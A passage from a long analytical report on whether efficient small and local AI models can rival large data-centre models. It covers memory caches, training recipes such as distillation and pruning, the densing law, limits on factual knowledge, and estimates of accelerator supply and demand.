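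The difference is just as important on phones. Qwen3 8B would need 19 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens, more than an iPhone 18 Pro's entire memory. Gemma 4 E2B, which is small enough for phones, needs at most 2.4 GB for about the same length because many of its layers reuse other layers' caches. Deleting old tokens from the caches of its windowed layers reduces this further.

Long contexts also slow a device down. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that decode speed drops by 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens, and for some models, the time spent reading the cache explains this drop well. With Qwen3 8B at 4 bits, the laptop reads a third more bytes per generated token at 10,000 tokens of context than with an empty cache, and twice as many at 30,000, which lowers the maximum decode speed by 25% and 50%. But Llama 3.1 70B's weights are so large that reading its cache should slow decoding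 by only 8% at 10,000 tokens, and by 30% only past 50,000. If large models slow down as early as the article reports, the extra arithmetic of attention or poorly tuned software must also be slowing them.

The newer designs should largely remove the slowdown from reading the cache. By a rough estimate, V4 Flash reads less than half a gigabyte of cache per token even at a million tokens, compared with about 9 GB of weights in its 2-bit version. That would lower its maximum speed by about 5%. The article still describes the larger MoE models as marginal past 64,000 tokens on a 128 GB laptop. Some of those models use older attention designs and leave little memory to spare. For V4 Flash, the limit is more likely to be software that doesn't yet make full use of the compressed cache.

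## How small models are trained to do more per parameter

Mixture-of-experts layers, quantisation and more efficient attention reduce the memory or compute a model needs. Training determines how much a model of a given size can do, which matters most to people whose devices have a fixed amount of memory.

A model can be efficient because it takes little compute to train, takes little compute to run, or is capable for its size, and these goals often conflict. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B took more compute to train, but it needs about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, notes that "parameter efficiency" has no standard definition, so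 it is worth checking which kind of efficiency a claim refers to.

### Training far past the Chinchilla point

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, found that about 20 training tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss. Many developers adopted this rule, but it covers only the cost of training. A company that serves a model to the public also pays for every token the model processes, which costs less with a smaller model.

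Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add serving to the calculation:

total operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

The next step is to find the cheapest model that reaches a given loss. For a company that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the cheapest choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. This cuts the total cost by 28%. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

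| | Chinchilla-style model | Smaller model, longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.6 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| Operations for training | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Operations for serving | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total | 8.8 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |

The smaller model trains on about 330 tokens per parameter. The larger one trains on about 50, more than the usual 20, because the formula the paper takes from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a higher ratio at this scale.

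Operation counts can understate the benefit. Sardana and colleagues assume that a chip uses about 1% of its arithmetic capacity when generating answers, compared with 50% in training. On that assumption, a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens needs only 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Companies that serve large batches keep their chips busier, so they probably save less.

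When a model runs locally, the developer doesn't pay for serving it, and the memory of the user's device limits the number of parameters. The developer's best option is to choose a size that fits and train the model for as long as data and money allow. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test whether such long training still helps. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The others were tested only up to 1,000 or fewer, and they also improved throughout. But the models improved more slowly than scaling laws fitted to shorter runs predict, and each further reduction in loss took many more tokens than the last. Heavily trained models may also lose more quality when quantised.

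### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the student sees only which token came next in a text. If a sentence continues "the ship reached the harbour", the student learns to make "harbour" more likely. A teacher might give "harbour" a probability of 0.4, "port" 0.3 and "shore" 0.2, so the same sentence also tells the student which other words would have fitted. The loss for one token changes as follows:

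ordinary loss = −log (student's probability for the actual token)

distillation loss = −sum, over all tokens, of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely share in full. A developer can instead collect the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models this way, using answers from its reasoning model R1. The drawback is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so its training doesn't cover what to do after it makes a mistake of its own.

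On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write the answers while the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method with the alternatives:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | teacher | on every token |
| Reinforcement learning | student | sparse, often once per answer |
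| On-policy distillation | student | on every token |

McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model trained with on-policy distillation reached 70% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method, but some runs fail and it may not work as well on long tasks.

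Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran the largest controlled study of distillation during pretraining, the long first stage of training (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025). They used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but improving the teacher further makes the student worse. They call this the capacity gap and attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, which makes the teacher's predictions too hard for the student to imitate.

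Distillation also requires running the teacher. For every training token, a 3-billion-parameter student needs about 18 billion operations, and a 24-billion-parameter teacher adds another 48 billion. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training, beyond which ordinary training does at least as well. That threshold rises with the student's size, so larger students have more to gain from a teacher. The experiments used English web text and measured loss, so they don't show whether a teacher helps more with particular skills such as mathematics.

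### Cutting a large model down

A developer can make a small model by removing parts of a large one and retraining what is left, instead of starting from random weights. Mistral did this in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). It started from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion, each from an earlier training stage of the next larger model.

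At each step, Mistral keeps the layers whose output is largest relative to their input. It then rotates the vectors that pass between layers so that fewer numbers hold most of the information, and shortens them. It also drops the least active units in the feed-forward networks. The smaller model then learns from the output probabilities of the 24-billion-parameter parent. The table gives the models' scores before they were trained to follow instructions.

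| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista (problems with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The smallest model, with an eighth of its parent's parameters, beats the parent at mathematics but scores a quarter lower on facts and more than half lower on problems with images. Mistral found in tests that an instruction-tuned teacher greatly improves a student's mathematics but barely affects its knowledge, so much of the mathematics gain may come from the teacher's extra training rather than from the method itself.

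Mistral used 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. In Mistral's tests, its 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3 8B score almost the same on general knowledge (79.3 and 79.4 on MMLU-Redux), and Mistral's scores higher on facts and mathematics. The final stage of training Mistral's model took at most about a sixth of the operations that Qwen3 8B needed. This includes the teacher model's computation, but not the training of the parent or the 14-billion-parameter stage in between.

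Nvidia had tested the main steps earlier, in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). When it cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion, retraining with a teacher worked better than ordinary retraining with the same compute. Cutting in two steps, with retraining in between, gave a 12% higher MMLU score than cutting once.

Removing too many layers can cause damage to reasoning that retraining doesn't repair. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling. The smaller model kept only 49% of the original's score on school arithmetic and 34% on a programming test. Nvidia reported better results after further fine-tuning, so the published model may have needed more of it.

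### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Small models have improved most at tasks where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, check them and try again, because answers written that way are more often correct.

Mistral first trains on examples of long reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming and visual problems. A later stage covers open-ended requests, where another language model scores the answers against a list of criteria. Mistral raised the length limit from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because many attempts reached it.

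The 3-billion-parameter model's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 33.8 before this training to 53.4 after it, and the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.9 to 71.2. The test settings differed, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the larger model seems to have benefited more. On AIME 2025, the larger model scored 85.0 after the training and the smaller one scored 72.1.

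### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest tried to put a single number on this kind of progress. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as follows:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

If a 3-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3. To find the reference size, the researchers trained models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. They fitted a second curve, partly based on larger existing models, that predicts test scores from loss. They then worked backwards from a model's test score to a loss, and from that loss to the reference size, assuming that the reference model trains on 1 trillion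 tokens.

They applied this to 29 open-weight models that had not been instruction-tuned, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density among available models doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The version published in a journal in 2025 covers 51 models up to April of that year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

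Much of the increase comes from longer training. The reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion counts as denser even if nothing else about it is better. The law therefore describes how capable models are for their size, which may have taken a lot of training compute to achieve. The curve from loss to score also flattens near the top, so a small gain in score there translates into a large gain in reference size. Xiao and colleagues also found that most models made by pruning or distillation were less dense than the originals, probably because they got too little training afterwards. Mistral's results suggest that better recipes can avoid this.

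A more serious worry is that developers tune small models to well-known tests. Xiao and colleagues warn that some training data contains test questions and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. They also have a commercial stake in the result through ModelBest, which makes MiniCPM, one of the densest model families in the study.

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) provides a partial check by using newer tests to compare its smallest new model, E2B, with Gemma 3 27B, which came out about a year earlier.

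| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 67.4 | 70.7 |

The AIME 2026 problems can't be in E2B's pretraining data, which ends in January 2025. Its lead on them suggests a real improvement in mathematics, although later training may have prepared it for problems of this type. E2B also reasons at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 was not trained to do, so part of the gain requires extra tokens for every answer.

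A doubling every 3.5 months would shrink a model of fixed ability about elevenfold in a year. Google counts E2B as having 2.3 billion effective parameters, a twelfth of Gemma 3's 27 billion. E2B has 5 billion parameters in total, but nearly half are in lookup tables that a device can keep in slower storage because each token needs only a few rows. The reduction is only about fivefold by total parameters. The result is roughly in line with the law on mathematics and programming, but E2B still trails Gemma 3 on knowledge.

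Progress on laptops looks similar. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* scores models on an index of ability. Llama 3 70B, the best model that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro in May 2024, scored 10. Two years later, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with less than half as many parameters. The article says that intelligence on the laptop doubled every 10.7 months overall, but a doubled test score doesn't mean that ability has doubled.

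### Facts take up space

A model can learn a general method for solving equations, but it has to store facts it can't work out, such as the founding year of a small museum. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much models can store by training them on artificial facts with a known information content. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with weights rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a year within a range of five centuries (about 9 bits) takes up four or five parameters.

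By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In practice, small models fall far short. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, even after seeing each fact 100 times. Models learn a fact reliably only after many repetitions, and most obscure facts appear rarely in training data.

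Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether newer models store more facts per parameter than older ones, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest cover facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters.

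Among models of the same size, the share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points with each later month of release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, the share would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Even at the upper end of Li's range, 0.33 points, facts per parameter would double only about every 14 months. The Gemma and Ministral tables are consistent with this, as knowledge scores fall as the models get smaller while mathematics scores hold up or improve.

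Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than its active parameter count does. A model too small to store a fact can sometimes look it up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, search raised the score of Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 8.7 to 17.2 and the 31-billion-parameter version's score from 19.5 to 26.5. Search helps only if the model can form a useful query and the device can reach a good source.

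### Thinking longer instead of being larger

A small model can make up for some of its weakness by reasoning for longer or trying a problem several times. If arithmetic were the only limit, a model with 4 billion parameters could write more than three tokens for each one from a model with 14 billion.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that this overstates the case for small models because it leaves out the KV cache. The total cache a model reads while generating an answer grows with the square of the answer's length. This affects the smallest models most, since their caches are large relative to their size. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with over fifty times as many parameters, needs only 8 GB.

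Generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 takes about as much compute as generating 9,000 with the 4-billion-parameter version if one includes the cache, or 24,000 if one counts only the parameters. In tests on competition mathematics, it was better to use extra compute on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and on longer reasoning beyond that. For another family of models, the turning point was 7 billion.

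These results assume a data centre with large batches, where requests share each read of the weights. Sadhukhan and colleagues say the results may not apply to local use, and a rough calculation supports this. At 4 bits, the two Qwen3 models take up about 8 GB and 2.3 GB. Counting reads of both weights and cache, a laptop could generate about 19,000 tokens with the smaller model in the time it takes to generate 8,000 with the larger. Letting a small model think for longer is therefore much more worthwhile on a laptop than in a data centre. Attention designs with smaller caches help small models in both places.

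The user would still wait about two minutes for those 19,000 tokens on an M5 Max at its maximum speed, and about ten minutes on an iPhone 18 Pro. Longer thinking also doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

### How much small models depend on large ones

Small models rely on larger ones at several stages of training. Mistral derived its small models from a 24-billion-parameter model and trained them on that model's output probabilities. When Mistral trained its 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples without a teacher model, it repeated itself and often failed to stop. Training it on the output probabilities of a larger reasoning model reduced the problem and made later reinforcement learning more stable. The reinforcement learning stage also used another language model to judge open-ended answers.

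Other evidence suggests that using a teacher mainly saves compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data, a small model trained without a teacher reaches a loss at least as low as a distilled one. In some of their experiments, the student outperformed its teacher. Sardana and colleagues trained models without a teacher, and those models kept improving throughout training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also work without a teacher, at least once the model can solve some of them.

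A teacher doesn't have to be a frontier model. During pretraining, Mistral's students learned more from their 24-billion-parameter parent than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, as the capacity gap predicts, but the stronger teacher gave better results in the later stages. Small models would therefore probably keep improving for some time if companies stopped building larger ones, but more slowly and at a higher cost. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that training a teacher for a single student wastes compute, so distillation makes financial sense mainly for companies that have already paid for a large model for another reason.

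## The argument that efficiency will outweigh scale, premise by premise

Better design and training now let a laptop do work that needed a data centre a few years ago. Some people conclude that efficiency will soon matter more than scale. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accelerators will become abundant.
2. Once they are, much of AI's use will move onto devices that users own.
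3. Such a device has fixed memory, bandwidth and power, which cap the size of its models, so a model's design decides what it can do there.
4. Models within that cap will do most of what people want.
5. Therefore efficiency, not scale, will decide who leads in AI.

None of the writers discussed below defends all five steps. They defend different parts, sometimes for reasons that conflict with the rest.

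Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a new training recipe makes a 30-billion-parameter model as good as last year's 300-billion-parameter model. If the recipe improves the larger model just as much, the larger model stays ahead, and a company with both the recipe and the scale beats a company with only the recipe. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise that large models gain less from the same efficiencies. That is far from obvious, since large models use them too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, combines a mixture of experts, 4-bit weights and a compressed cache.

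### What "abundant" could mean

Calling accelerators abundant could mean that they are cheap, easy to get or widely owned. If they are cheap or easy to get, data centres can buy more of them too, so people need another reason to run models at home.

Accelerators are already abundant in the sense that they are widely owned, because every recent smartphone contains one. A billion phones with 12 GB of memory each could together store more than eight million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, but no single phone could hold even one per cent of the model. Each phone's memory caps the size of the model it can run, however much memory the phones have in total.

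### Why economise if chips are plentiful?

If accelerators become plentiful, developers should have less reason to save computation, so abundance is an odd basis for a case for efficiency. Several advocates of smaller models start from scarcity instead. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point to data centres that take years to build and to limits on the electricity grid. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) argues against scaling because it finds that demand for compute grows faster than performance, despite efficiency gains.

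One possible solution to the puzzle is that when one input becomes plentiful, another becomes the bottleneck. More arithmetic capacity doesn't help a laptop that can't read a model's weights any faster. But accelerators normally include memory, so if complete accelerators become cheap, fast memory does too, and people can run larger models. Abundance therefore makes efficiency more important only if arithmetic becomes plentiful while memory or power stays scarce. That is plausible for phones, which can get rid of only a few watts of heat whatever their chips cost, but less plausible for desktop computers.

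Suppose that processors are free, but memory and electricity are not. The owner of an M5 Max laptop could add as many arithmetic units as the power supply allowed. The laptop would then read long prompts much faster, but it would generate answers no faster. A data centre would gain at least as much, because it also reads prompts and could serve larger batches before arithmetic slowed them down. It would also still spread the energy used to read the weights over many customers. Free processors would therefore give people little reason to switch from data centres to local models. Methods that save only arithmetic would lose much of their value, but smaller weights and caches would still save money on laptops and in data centres.

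If every household owned an H100, people could run models locally, but they would also have to prefer doing so. The GPU's 80 GB of memory would hold the 63 GB file of gpt-oss-120b, so most people could have a fairly capable private assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 18 H100s for its weights alone. A household that used its GPU for an hour a day would leave it idle 96% of the time, and most of its arithmetic capacity would go unused even during that hour. Two dozen neighbours could do better by putting their GPUs in one building with fast links between them, which would make it a small data centre. They could then run Kimi K3.1 Pro and share each reading of the weights. Some households would still keep their GPU at home for privacy, or because gpt-oss-120b was good enough for them.

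### Queries, revenue or the hardest work

Whether efficiency "dominates" depends on whether one counts queries or spending. In a simulated day of traffic, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that four small local models could correctly handle 80.7% of queries, which left 19.3% for a model with 235 billion parameters. If each answer from the large model costs ten times as much as one from a small model, the large model accounts for about 70% of spending. Developers of free local models may earn less than the remaining 30%, because users pay hardware makers and electricity companies instead.

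For the hardest work, it matters whether performance has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a small fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger engine makes no difference to a human opponent. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

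Whether a skill has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. The error rates in this table are invented, and both models improve tenfold.

| | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Large model, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
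| Small model, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Large model, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

On the short task, the large model's lead shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9, but the large model can still complete tasks ten times as long as the small one can. A software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours will eventually notice little difference between the two models, but one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible will keep choosing the large one.

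A small lead can also be worth a great deal if only the best performer gets paid, as when a government awards a contract to the developer of the highest-scoring model. Fogelson and colleagues expect a mixed future, with advanced capabilities spreading widely in some fields and staying with a few rich companies in others. The claim that efficiency will outweigh scale is therefore easiest to defend when measured by the number of queries, and hardest for long tasks or competitive work.

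### From mainframes to personal computers

The historical case for local AI compares it to the personal computer. From 1946 to 2009, the amount of computation per unit of energy doubled about every 18 months, and much of the world's computing moved from shared mainframes to PCs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that this shift happened once PCs could meet people's needs within the power limits of a personal device, without ever having to outperform mainframes. They believe AI is approaching a similar point. Large central machines answer most queries today, as in the 1960s, although 77% of requests to ChatGPT are for practical guidance, information or writing.

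The history shows that a weaker machine can take over many uses while a stronger one is still available. It also shows that industry leadership can change, since Microsoft and Intel gained more from the PC than IBM, the leading mainframe maker, did. But PCs did not end central computing, and people now use them to send queries to data centres. Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't expect large models to disappear either. They write that "Frontier labs are right to build large models" and that local inference could take over the simpler requests.

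Sharing a machine also saves more now than it did then. Time-sharing kept an expensive mainframe busy, but two users' programs still needed about twice as much computation as one. When two people use the same language model, each reading of its weights can serve both. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, serving 64 requests together on data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as serving them one at a time. Early PC owners often had no fast connection to a mainframe, whereas almost everyone with a smartphone can now reach a data centre within a fraction of a second.

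Another problem is the study's measure of progress, accuracy per watt. It rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, doubling about every ten months, much faster than the historical rate for computers. But most of this gain came from the best local model's success rate, which rose from 23.2% to 71.3%. The rest came from a drop in average power, from about 293 watts to 171 (calculated from the published figures). A success rate can't exceed 100%, so on the same queries it can contribute at most another factor of 1.4. Any further gains would have to come from lower power, or from harder queries that the study didn't include.

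### Other routes to smaller models

AI agents break a job into many small steps, most of them repetitive. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue that small models are powerful enough for many of these steps, suit them better than large models and cost less. They call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there for one user's agents. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

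The proposal relies on an agent's steps being narrow. The agent's software typically needs each reply in one fixed format, so it makes little use of a large model's general abilities. A developer can record the agent's requests, group similar ones and fine-tune a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Large models would handle only the steps that need general reasoning or open conversation.

This is a good case for small models, but not necessarily for running them on people's own devices, because a cloud company could host the same specialist models. Belcak and colleagues also concede that one heavily used general model might be cheaper to run than many specialists that each receive little traffic, and they write that "the jury is still out" on that question.

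In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. She argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with under a twentieth of the parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits methods that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and having models write out their reasoning. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on particular tasks.

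The examples compare newer small models with older large ones. They show that a company can't rely on size alone to stay ahead, but they don't show that size has stopped helping. Testing that requires comparing models of the same generation, and Llama 3 70B is better than Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B is also small only in parameters, since it took more compute to train than Chinchilla. Hooker herself expects part of future progress to come from using more compute while a model answers, which is another form of scale.

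David Rosenthal's *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, is mainly about cost and control. Rosenthal expects the vast majority of inference to happen locally, leaving data centres for training and for models that almost nobody can afford. A company that runs open-weight models on its own machines can control its spending, keep its data private and avoid depending on a supplier that might cut it off. He also thinks the leading AI companies are financially fragile. He cites an estimate that AI companies will owe $852 billion for computing in 2027 and 2028, several times their present revenue.

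Some of Rosenthal's evidence concerns models that are cheap but large. In a Bloomberg test, Kimi K3 built a shopping website for $11.99, compared with $48.99 for Claude Fable 5, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Rosenthal quotes the financial journalist Toby Nangle, who points out that such models still need data centres. They therefore threaten Anthropic and OpenAI more than they threaten the companies that build the data centres. Rosenthal also mentions a $94,000 desktop computer that can run trillion-parameter models. A firm with hundreds of employees might well buy one, since it could batch their requests, but few individuals would. His case is much stronger for companies with their own servers than for people with laptops.

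His figures also show how much closed models' share depends on whether it is measured by requests or by spending. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, closed models' share of requests fell from three fifths to a quarter during 2026. If requests to closed models cost four times as much as the others, as in Bloomberg's test, closed models would still take 57% of the spending.

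In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025), whose earlier work on quantisation favoured 4-bit weights, argues from physical limits. As transistors shrink, he writes, arithmetic takes fewer resources but moving data takes relatively more. In his view, GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, apart from gains that manufacturers can make only once, such as lower precision. Since steady progress needs exponentially more resources, he expected scaling to last one or two more years. He also expects better software to let small operators run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as frontier companies run theirs, which would make the companies' infrastructure much less valuable.

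These reasons contradict the premise that accelerators will become abundant, because Dettmers expects hardware to stop getting much better for its price. They also don't favour efficiency as the deciding factor, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects the winners to be those who put "good enough" AI to the widest use. Dan Fu of Together AI disagrees about the limits. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply, in which he argues that developers leave much of current chips' capacity unused and could gain another order of magnitude by designing software and hardware together.

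Dettmers also suspected that AI progress was reaching a plateau, but frontier models kept improving in 2026. Rosenthal's post quotes a Citi Research assessment that, by mid-September, the open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed every closed frontier model more than three months old. This counts against a plateau, though it doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale.

### The case for data centres, and for using both

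In *No, local models will not win*, Goedecke doubts both that AI will move onto personal devices and that small models will be good enough. He argues that people choose the strongest model in their price range. Within a year, he says, a laptop may run a model about as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, but by then people will consider it too weak. He also estimates that running a model at home takes about 30 times the resources of running it in a data center, because a single user can't fill a batch and consumer GPUs are less efficient.

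He can imagine local models winning if governments banned AI data centres, or if large models stopped improving while small ones caught up. They could also win if a 30-billion-parameter model became good enough for almost everything. He thinks this is unlikely because even models that do frontier mathematics still can't refactor a large codebase as well as he can.

Many of these writers could accept a division of labour. Goedecke wouldn't be surprised if most AI use in five years went through a local model that passed the hard work to a data centre. Small models would then handle most queries, though data centres would still do most of the computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that chooses the right model for 80% of queries and falls back on the large model for the rest. It used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. They attribute the saving mainly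 to the smaller models, since the laptop-class chip in their tests delivered less accuracy per watt than data-centre chips running the same models.

Companies have started to sell products of this kind. Perplexity's Portable Computer, an AI agent that Rosenthal describes, starts every task on the user's machine and asks permission before sending a step to a frontier model in the cloud.

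## Whether accelerators will become abundant

At the end of 2026, accelerators are scarce, and so is the memory they compete for with phones and laptops. The argument for efficiency, however, starts from the premise that accelerators will be abundant.

### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips, the GB200 and GB300 GPUs, by the end of 2025, and they provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that they all serve Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, at 35 or more tokens per second for each user.

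These GPUs come in racks of 72. For each rack, Epoch AI works out how long the arithmetic takes and how long the memory traffic takes, and counts only the longer of the two, because a chip can do both at once. For B requests with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the result for a GB200 rack is:

time in milliseconds = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)

The 869 milliseconds are spent reading the weights, and arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 requests. Epoch AI then accounts for a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time for the large model to check, and adjusts the result to fit 111 measured runs. Real chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth.

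That gives 400,000 output tokens per second for each GB200 rack and 20 billion for all the chips together. The total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical for coding agents, and to 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

If the roughly 14 million software developers who use AI every day all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, Epoch AI estimates that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. It puts demand growth at about 10 times a year and expects the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4 times a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9 times a year. With 25,000-token prompts, the developers' demand would exceed the capacity of these chips within about five months at the top of the range and in about three years at the bottom. With 128,000-token prompts, demand at the top of the range would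 already be eight times what the chips can deliver.

The tenfold growth rate is the weakest part of this. It comes from the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed, which was limited by their capacity. If the count rose tenfold while the capacity to serve a fixed model rose 3.4-fold, much of the difference must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how large the models behind these tokens were, and that price changes also affected use. The figure shows that people want many more tokens each year, but not how many they would buy from a large model at a constant price.

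A more direct sign of scarcity is that Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, as Epoch AI notes. Money has not been the obstacle so far. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On that trend, it would reach $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

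### Memory as the bottleneck

An accelerator consists of a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Different companies make the two parts, and a shortage of either limits how many accelerators can be built.

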